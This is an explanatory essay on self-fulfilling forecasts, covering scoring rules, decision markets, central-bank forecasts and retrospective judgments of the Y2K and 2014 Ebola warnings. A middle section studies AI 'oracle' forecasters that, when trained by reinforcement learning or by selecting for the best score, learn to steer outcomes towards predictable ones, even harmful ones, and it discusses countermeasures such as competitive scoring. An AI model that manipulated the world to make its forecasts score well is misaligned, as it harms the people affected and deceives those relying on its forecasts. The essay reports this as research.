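Switching to another strictly proper rule does not solve the problem. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every such rule there are cases in which exactly one forecast would come true and a different forecast scores better. It also shows that when the outcome's response to the forecast is chosen at random from a broad class of smooth responses, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 100% almost never comes true. Close to the honest forecast, the penalty for a lie grows with the square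 of its size, while the gain from a more predictable outcome usually grows in proportion to its size, so a small enough lie then raises the forecaster's expected score.

The gap between the best-scoring forecast and the truth depends on how strongly people respond to the forecast. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the gap is at most the slope of the response times the forecast's distance from 50%. If the true chance is 0.64 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast, the honest forecast is 80%, but the best-scoring one is 90%, which makes the true chance 82%. The gap is eight points, which equals the limit of 0.2 × 40.

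In simulations with straight-line responses, Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. But they generated the responses at random, so this doesn't indicate how large the errors would be with a real audience.

If the forecaster's influence on a yes-or-no event has a known limit, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired. But the payments become absurd, since an expert might gain or lose millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and only a few cents near one-half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error in every case.

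### AI forecasters and how they learn

Some researchers have proposed making very capable AI safer by building an "oracle", a system that makes forecasts but does not pursue goals of its own. But an oracle that chose its forecasts to get the best score would have an incentive to influence the world. Hudson (2024) gives the worst case in *Joint Scoring Rules*: "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one". The evidence so far comes from theory and small simulations, not from deployed forecasters.

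Whether an AI system learns to steer outcomes depends partly on its training. Treutlein and Hudson compare several training methods in a 2023 post on the AI Alignment Forum. The usual method moves each forecast towards what happened, without accounting for the forecast's effect on the outcome. In the toy shop example, shoppers respond weakly enough to the forecast that repeated retraining converges, so this method would bring the model to the correct forecast of 50%.

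Other methods try out different forecasts and favour those that scored best. Policy gradients and Q-learning, both from reinforcement learning, can work this way and would train the shop's model to publish 0% or 100%. Developers can produce the same effect by accident if they train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best total score. A company that promotes analysts with the best records may likewise favour those who influence events.

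When each trader is small, prediction markets tend towards forecasts that come true, because no single trader gains much by moving the outcome. But *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with market prices, cites an argument that when there is feedback, the price is occasionally fragile because traders use it as a shared reference point.

Ordinary training is only a partial safeguard, because it can still settle on a harmful forecast when several different forecasts would each come true if made. Hudson also warns that a model trained only on past data may start to steer outcomes after deployment, once its forecasts can affect them.

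### Scores that do not reward steering

A forecaster could publish a separate forecast for each possible decision, but this creates a new reason to lie. Suppose a company is choosing between project A, which has a 50% chance of success, and project B, which has a 25% chance. An honest forecaster leads it to choose A and gets an expected Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A forecaster who claims that A has only a 20% chance leads it to choose B and gets 0.19. The company never tries A, so nobody will find out that the 20% was false.

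Boeken and colleagues adapt this example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. They also prove more generally that if nothing is known about how decisions depend on forecasts, no ordinary scoring rule can guarantee honest forecasts, even for the option chosen. This is because the decision-maker might pick the more predictable option only after seeing a particular false number for it.

One of their solutions is to score only the error in the forecast and leave out the unpredictability of the event. For the toy, a forecast of 100% would then score 0.04 and the honest 50% would score zero. But this requires estimating the true chance from repeated outcomes. If the shop publishes 100% for 100 similar toys and 80 sell out, the estimated error is

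(0.8 − 1)² − 0.8 × 0.2/99 ≈ 0.038

The second term corrects for chance variation in the sample. The method needs at least two outcomes under each decision, so it cannot score a forecast for a single election. It also cannot detect a lie about a decision that nobody takes.

Decision markets, such as the policy markets that Robin Hanson proposed, have the same problem. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager choosing between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert reports honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because the expert improved only the forecast for A. The expert can instead get A hired and collect a reward by pushing the forecast for B below 70%.

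Chen and colleagues prove that a market can reward honesty about every option only if the manager might choose any of them. The market divides the score for each option by that option's chance of being chosen. If the manager hires the less promising developer 5% of the time, scores for that developer are multiplied by 20. The expert's expected reward therefore doesn't depend on which developer seems likely to get the job.

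This requires the manager to sometimes make a choice that looks worse. Reducing the chance to 0.1% makes such choices rarer, but scores for that developer then count 1,000 times as much. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that small probabilities make the rewards highly variable and the possible losses large. Few decision-makers would agree to a lottery that included a disastrous option. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes using such markets for real decisions as a hard problem.

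A decision-maker who wants only a recommendation doesn't need a lottery. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how to pay a single expert so that the expert earns most by recommending the option the decision-maker would prefer. Boeken and colleagues show how to get an accurate forecast for the chosen option as well. The decision-maker pays the expert according to the value of the result, plus a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make recommending a worse option more profitable. But the decision-maker has to put a value on every possible result, which is often difficult.

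Hudson proposes making two or more forecasters compete. Each one's score is compared with the average score of the others, so a more predictable outcome gives nobody an advantage. Suppose one forecaster falsely gives project A a 20% chance and a rival honestly gives it 50%. If the company believes the more favourable forecast for each project, it still chooses A, and the dishonest forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.09 worse than the rival's. If the company chose B and both had given it 25%, they would tie.

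Hudson tested the effect of competition in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A model trained without competition became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all actions, and the simulated decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With competition, accuracy and results both kept improving.

The proofs assume that all the forecasters have the same information. The method also requires the forecast to affect the outcome only through the decision, so it would not stop a forecaster from influencing shoppers who read the forecast themselves.

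### Forecasts for a policymaker

A forecaster who doesn't prefer any particular outcome can still have a reason to publish a biased forecast. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2024) models a forecaster who wants only a low squared error but is unsure how strongly a policymaker will react to the forecast.

Suppose inflation will be 5% if the central bank does nothing, and its target is 2%. The bank will either ignore the forecast or lower inflation by the full gap between the forecast and the target, with equal probability. The forecaster could publish either of these numbers:

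| Forecast | Inflation if the bank ignores it | Inflation if the bank reacts | Average inflation | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5% | 3% | 4% | 1.0 |
| 3.8% | 5% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 0.9 |

The forecast of 4% is right on average, but 3.8% has the lower squared error because a forecast closer to the target prompts a smaller reaction from the central bank, which makes inflation less variable. If the forecaster knew exactly how the bank would react, they would have no reason to bias the forecast.

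Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu use the model to interpret the Green Book, the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for the committee that sets US interest rates. Its inflation forecasts were too high for long periods and too low for others. Economists often take such bias as a sign that forecasters are irrational or that they consider errors in one direction worse than errors in the other. In the model, the forecasts tend to be too low when inflation is heading above the target and too high when it is heading below.

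The relation between forecast and actual inflation also changed. In the late 1980s, inflation was about one percentage point higher on average when the forecast was one point higher. By the mid-2000s the relation had turned negative, and it later disappeared. The model can explain why it disappeared. If policy on average fully offsets expected departures from the target, inflation averages the target whether the forecast was high or low. The forecasts then appear useless, although the bank needed them to keep inflation on target.

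Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu offer this as an interpretation and leave formal testing to later work. The model can produce almost any relation between forecasts and inflation, depending on how strong and how uncertain the policy response is. It is also unclear how far the model applies, because the staff often assumed a path for interest rates instead of predicting what the committee would do. A wrong assumption could bias the forecasts even if the staff weren't trying to reduce the error.

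### True forecasts that hide mistakes

In *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens (2023) argue that self-fulfilling forecasts are dangerous partly because they come true. Such forecasts produce "errors without error signals", because no failed prediction prompts people to look for the mistake.

In one thought experiment, two police captains receive daily predictions of where crime will be high, but a software fault has made the predictions essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted areas, where they record more crime because more of them are there to see it. The other captain changes which officers go to those areas but not how many. After a month, the second captain notices that the predictions do not match the records, while the first thinks they work and may come to trust them more.

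The problem can arise even when everyone understands the feedback. Suppose doctors use a test to predict that a patient in a coma will not recover, and therefore withdraw life support. That may be the right decision, but the patient's death is not evidence that the test was accurate. If the doctors treat it as evidence, they will trust the test more with every patient who dies.

It can also be hard to hold anyone responsible. The forecaster can say that their job was only to predict, and the person who acted can say that the forecast seemed reliable. King and Mertens recommend closer coordination between forecasters and the people who use their forecasts, but companies often keep analysts separate from the managers who act on their numbers.

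### Accuracy or a good outcome

A forecaster who expects people to respond may be tempted to publish whatever number will lead to the best result. In a 1968 experiment, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that a test had identified pupils who were about to make unusual progress. They had chosen these pupils, about a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later, those pupils' IQ scores had risen more than the others'. Later reviewers warned against overstating the effect, but the false forecast may have helped some children.

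The forecast could influence the outcome only because the teachers did not know it was false. King and Mertens argue that once everyone knows a forecast is meant to make itself come true, it no longer works as a forecast. People can still coordinate openly around a published number, as chip companies did with their roadmap, but that number is partly a plan, and its publishers should say so.

Altering a forecast to influence behavior can harm people who use it for other purposes. Suppose a health agency expects 620 hospital patients but publishes 900 to scare people into staying home. The hospital may then postpone operations to free beds it will not need. If only 400 patients arrive, the agency can say that the warning worked, and nobody can tell from the error whether the agency exaggerated or its model was wrong. If people find out, they may treat a later, honest forecast of 900 as if it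 meant 620.

The agency can avoid this by publishing its honest forecast alongside a separate recommendation to stay at home. The recommendation may frighten fewer people than a false number would, and in an emergency more people could die as a result. But to choose a false number, the agency would need to know how people respond to false numbers, and it would be deciding for them without telling them.

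The bias in the central-bank example does not have to mislead the policymaker. In one version of Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's model, the policymaker knows the forecaster's rule and can work out the original information from the published number. A member of the public who does not know the rule cannot do this.

When any one of several forecasts would come true if published, as in the bank-run model, a forecaster can choose the least harmful one without publishing anything false. A newspaper could forecast that only 25% of depositors will withdraw early, but it should add that the figure depends on the other depositors staying calm.

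### What to disclose and when to withhold

A forecast should state what response it assumes and whether it includes the effect of its own publication. The hospital forecast could read: "We expect 900 patients if schools stay open and 500 if they close. We think there is a 70% chance they will close, so our overall forecast is 620." If the overall figure also allows for people staying at home after reading it, the forecaster should say so and estimate how much this changes the figure.

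The forecaster should state the condition in the same sentence as the number, or readers may overlook it, as many did with Imperial College's Report 9. The forecaster should also write down what response they assumed before publishing. Otherwise they can easily explain away any error by claiming that people reacted.

The case for withholding a forecast is strongest when publishing it would cause most of the harm and readers could do little to prevent it, as with a prediction that a sound bank will fail. The forecaster can instead privately warn the regulator, which may be able to lend to the bank or guarantee its deposits.

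If the bank is insolvent regardless of the forecast, withholding the forecast may only shift losses onto depositors who have not heard about the insolvency. The forecaster may not know whether the bank is solvent, and the bank's supporters will say it is in either case. Someone independent of both the bank and the forecaster should therefore review the decision to withhold, and set a date for publishing the forecast and the reasons for the delay.

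Withholding a forecast can also reveal it. If a newspaper publishes a risk rating for every bank each Friday and leaves one out, depositors will guess why. The newspaper would do better to decide in advance which kinds of forecast it will never publish, even when the news is good.

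## Judging a warning after people have acted on it: Y2K and Ebola

If a forecaster warns of a disaster and it does not happen, either people prevented it or it was never going to happen. The outcome alone is weak evidence about which explanation is right. Suppose the chance of no disaster is 95% if the threat was real and people dealt with it, and 99% if there was no threat. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand should then raise the probability of a false alarm only from 50% to 51%.

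When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, people often conclude that the preparations were unnecessary. The better preparations work, the less necessary they seem, which is known as the preparedness paradox. Officials can make the opposite mistake and credit their own work whenever a disaster doesn't happen.

Other evidence can tell the explanations apart:

- Places that did little. If a real threat would have left an unprepared place unharmed only 20% of the time, and the place is unharmed, the chance of a false alarm rises from 50% to 83%.
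- Failures before the deadline. If the threat is real, some of the damage usually comes early.
- The size of the action's known effects. If treatment can explain only half the gap between forecast and outcome, something else has to explain the rest.
- What the forecast assumed. As with Imperial College's Report 9, people may have acted when the forecast assumed they would not.

### The Y2K fault and the warnings

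Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits. In 2000, a program that read 00 as 1900 would calculate that a loan made in 1995 had been running for minus 95 years. According to The Conversation, programmers either rewrote the software to store four digits or changed it to read 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050 and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999. Many people also worried about embedded systems, the chips built into equipment such as lifts and power stations, where the only fix might be new hardware.

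The United States spent about $100 billion on the Y2K problem, and estimates of worldwide spending ranged from about $300 billion to $500 billion. When the date changed, no country suffered a serious disruption. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down, and a US spy satellite system failed temporarily.

The Y2K warnings included several different forecasts. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) quotes John Koskinen, who led the US government's effort, as saying that "the world as we knew it would end" if people did no more work after early 1998. That forecast was conditional, and people did keep working. *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (International Information Programs, 1999) reports that by November 1999 he was forecasting that US power, telephone, financial and transport networks "will make a successful transition". This later forecast took the repairs into account,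 and it was right.

Other forecasts that took account of how far repairs had progressed were wrong. Also in November 1999, the British body Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, because those countries seemed to have done too little repair work. The error could be excused only if they made the repairs in the last few weeks before the new year, or if Taskforce 2000 had overlooked repairs already made.

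### Quiggin's case against the spending

Quiggin argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. He thinks organisations should have repaired the few critical systems that have to run continuously and fixed the rest only if they failed, a policy called "fix on failure".

Quiggin's main evidence comes from countries and firms that did little to prepare for Y2K. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. Surveys found that many of America's 23 million small firms were not ready. None of these groups reported serious trouble.

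The second argument is that faults should have started appearing in 1999, because many systems process future dates and many organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999. Gartner, a consultancy, expected 35% of failures to occur that year, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate of the number of critical failures in 2000 was zero, even without further repairs.

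Quiggin also explains why managers might overspend. A manager who did nothing and whose systems then failed could expect a lawsuit, while one who spent too much could credit the spending when nothing went wrong. These incentives make waste plausible but don't show how much there was.

### Testing the arguments

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the main official reply, came from the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem and concluded that the spending was necessary. Koskinen agreed in an interview, *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000). The committee and Koskinen were both judging their own work, but Quiggin wasn't neutral either, since he had written in 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble.

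The argument from 1999 is strong if critical systems follow Gartner's pattern. If six critical failures had been due in 2000, about three should have occurred in 1999, and the chance of seeing none would have been only 4%. But a Gartner chart in the Senate report shows failures of embedded systems clustering at the new year, so a quiet 1999 is weak evidence about those systems. Organisations had also been making repairs for several years by then. The argument is therefore a better case for spending less in late 1999 than for never having started the repairs.

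The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which Koskinen chaired, cited surveys in which more than 70% of companies had already experienced Y2K glitches before 2000. The public noticed almost none of them. The fault was therefore real and widespread, but companies could usually correct it quickly, which fits Quiggin's policy well. However, they might not have coped as easily if they had made no preparations and many faults had appeared at once.

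Defenders of the spending said countries such as Italy depended less on computers. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with United Nations backing, found that spending roughly matched dependence. But its own index, which adjusts for the number of automated systems, ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, so lower dependence cannot explain the gap. Quiggin adds that less advanced countries should have had more of the old software that was most at risk.

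Countries that started Y2K repairs late could do the same work for much less. In 1996, repairs cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code. Automated tools later cut this to a few cents, and early starters had already found out which equipment needed no attention. Low spending is therefore poor evidence that a country did little. Quiggin asks why Australia should not have waited too. One country could have, but if every country had waited, there would have been no tools or test results to use.

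The Senate committee also thought that forecasters had underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999. Some organisations set their computers' clocks back, and others put extra staff on standby or ran equipment by hand. These measures help explain why so little went wrong. Most of them were cheap, which also suggests that a less expensive strategy could have worked.

Some faults went unreported. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, listed no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. According to Deseret News, the Senate report lists malfunctions at 15% of small French firms and an Italian court system that erased all its data for 1999. Thousands of small faults like these may have gone unreported out of embarrassment, but nobody could have hidden a national power cut.

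The evidence settles more about some systems than others:

| Systems | Most useful evidence | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded chips | Tests in late 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, against the 2 to 3% projected about a year earlier, and a "failure" often left the service running | Forecasts of mass failure were far too high |
| Small firms' software | Some shops that skipped a free upgrade charged customers' cards twice, but firms fixed most faults quickly | Most small firms could have waited for faults to appear |
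| Large, old business and government systems | Heavy users mostly repaired them in advance and found many faults | Many would have failed, but nobody knows at what cost |
| Critical systems that run continuously | Even Italy worked on these | Very little, because there is no good unrepaired comparison |

Italy made only limited repairs, so comparing it with countries that ran full repair programmes doesn't show what would have happened with no repairs at all. The comparison supports Quiggin's view that much of the extra spending was avoidable, but it doesn't show how much was wasted. Quiggin found no serious official study of costs and benefits in Australia or the United States. Such a study would also have to count side effects such as modern equipment and new faults. In Milwaukee, software updated for Y2K put so many errors into the telephone directory that the company had to reprint a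 section.

The spending could have been reasonable at the time even if it was unnecessary. In 1998, officials were working with a projected chip failure rate of 2 to 3%. Engineers had to test the chips to find out that this rate was thousands of times too high, so some tests were worth paying for even though they found nothing wrong.

### The 2014 Ebola projection

In September 2014, Ebola was spreading rapidly in West Africa. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, published CDC's projections for Liberia and Sierra Leone:

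| Assumption | Projection |
|---|---|
| No further intervention or change in behaviour | 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million including unreported ones |
| 70% of patients isolated by late December, with safe burials | Epidemic almost over by 20 January |
| Expansion of treatment units starts on 23 September | Peak of 1,335 new cases a day |
| The same expansion starts a month later | Peak of 4,178 new cases a day |

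The modellers added that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" if governments quickly delivered and sustained the help they had promised. The whole epidemic, including Guinea, ended with 28,610 reported cases.

Since help did arrive, the fair comparison is with a scenario that included it. Thomas Frieden, then head of CDC, and Damon use this comparison to defend the model in *Ebola in West Africa* (2015). With urgent action, the model projected 10,000 to 27,000 cases in Liberia by late January, and they put the actual number at 8,500 to 24,000. Modellers later took a similar approach to COVID-19, scoring scenarios only while their assumptions held.

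The lower figures count only reported cases, and that projection was about 18% too high, which is good for a forecast made four months ahead. The upper figures are weaker evidence because they rely on CDC's assumption of 2.5 actual cases for every reported one. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) lowered this factor to 1.5 for Liberia. If 1.5 had been right throughout, the true total would have been about 13,000, less than half the upper projection.

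### How much of the gap the response explains

The projection that assumed no action is harder to judge. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, report that CDC's model had projected about 23,000 reported cases in Liberia by 31 October if nothing changed. Liberia reported 6,525, about 16,500 fewer. They estimate that treatment units, community care and safer burials prevented 9,097 cases from 23 September onwards, or 55% of the difference. Earlier measures, other changes in behaviour or errors in the original projection would have to explain the remaining 7,400.

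Even the 55% is not an independent check, because Washington and Meltzer used the same model and inferred how many patients were in isolation by adjusting the shares until the model matched the case counts.

Field data provide more direct evidence. *Decreased Ebola Transmission after Rapid Response to Outbreaks in Remote Areas* covers nine outbreaks in rural Liberia, where transmission fell by 94% after community interventions began. Some of those outbreaks might have faded anyway. But patients isolated in treatment units were 90% less likely to infect others than patients who died in the community. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how ill they were, but with a gap this large, isolation probably helped.

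### Whether the epidemic was already slowing

A small change in the growth rate makes a large difference to a projection this long. Starting from 8,000 cases on 30 September, the total reaches about 390,000 by 20 January if it doubles every 20 days, but only about 106,000 if it doubles every 30 days.

There is good evidence that growth in Ebola cases would have slowed without a large international response. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) found that cases within most districts grew more slowly than exponentially from the first few rounds of infection. This happened even in Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, before any large intervention. Ebola spreads mainly within families and at burials, so it can run out of close contacts to infect, and frightened people change their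 behaviour. National totals hid the slowing because outbreaks kept starting in new districts.

Chretien, Riley and George (2015), in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, found that 18 of 22 models that assumed no new measures also overestimated cases. Average errors were 90% lower in models that included a restraint on growth. This does not show that the epidemic would have slowed by itself, because the restraint could have stood in for measures that people took. The district data are better evidence, since some of the slowing came before those measures.

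Meltzer and colleagues at CDC did not have that evidence when they made the projection. The district data became public only in November. *Early Epidemic Dynamics of the West African 2014 Ebola Outbreak*, another analysis of data from August, found little sign of slowing in Liberia. But Meltzer and colleagues wrote that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months, and their highest figures were for almost five months after their last data. They could have avoided that error without knowing how the epidemic would end.

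Rivers (2014) argued in *Ebola* that case counts below the projected baseline were an early sign that the response was working. This is true only if the baseline was not too high.

### What the warning itself changed

The response may have worked even if the published warning didn't cause it. In Lofa County, cases started to fall in late August, and *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes* attributes much of the decline to a larger treatment centre. In the county that contains Monrovia, Liberia's capital, new cases peaked in mid-September, according to *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases* (Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues, 2014). CDC released its projection on 23 September, so publication cannot have started either decline.

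The projection probably increased later aid. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues write in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* that US officials recommended a rapid increase partly because of the projection, and ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion by March 2015. Before publication, though, officials had already seen estimates and the United States had announced its main commitment.

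Some of the aid came too late to affect the peak. Stars and Stripes reports that the 11 treatment centres the United States built treated only 28 patients, and that cases had fallen sharply before the first centre opened. The empty beds might still have been useful if the disease had returned. Other aid, such as burial teams and rapid help for remote outbreaks, was more clearly useful.

News reports often emphasized the largest number. Sheridan (2014) reported that infections "could skyrocket to 1.4 million" in a "worst-case scenario", although the figure described what would happen if nothing changed, not the worst that could happen. In November, *Models overestimate Ebola cases* (Butler, 2014) reported that low case numbers were raising questions about whether models were useful in an outbreak. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) had called the estimates "a warning and a call to action".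 Chowell and colleagues think such dire estimates probably prompted a stronger response, but that does not make them accurate.

### Whether averted disasters reduce trust

The article in The Conversation claims that climate-change deniers and anti-vaccination activists often cite Y2K as a reason to distrust experts. It gives no data on how often they do this or whether the argument persuades anyone.

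The closest evidence, from research on false alarms and near misses, is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that US tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. A typical difference in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed South Carolina residents after two hurricanes missed them in 1996, and found that earlier false alarms had little effect on decisions to evacuate.

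In experiments by Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin, people took fewer precautions after a near miss if it seemed like a disaster that did not happen, and more if it seemed like one that almost happened. Publishing the faults that engineers found, or the infections that isolation prevented, might therefore help to protect trust. None of these studies tested disasters that people had deliberately prevented.

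Politicians may neglect prevention even if people still trust warnings. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that US voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

### A procedure for scoring a warning

Before publishing, the forecaster should write down:

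- the expected outcome with no further action and with each likely action, including ranges and an end date
- how to measure whether people took each action, such as the share of patients in isolation
- which places or groups will probably do little, and what should happen to them if the threat is real
- what early damage to expect, and by when
- what result would show that the warning was wrong, even if people act on it.

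Afterwards, someone who neither issued the warning nor spent the money should:

1. Find out what people actually did, including cheap, late and unreported measures.
2. Score the scenario closest to those conditions, and leave the others unscored.
3. Compare places that did more with places that did less, allowing for differences in exposure and for any help that one gave another.
4. Estimate the action's effect from data that the original model did not use, and compare it with the gap between the no-action forecast and the outcome.
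5. Check that the action came before the improvement, and that the warning came before the action.
6. Give separate verdicts on whether the threat was real, whether the action worked and whether the warning prompted it, and report how much of the gap remains unexplained.
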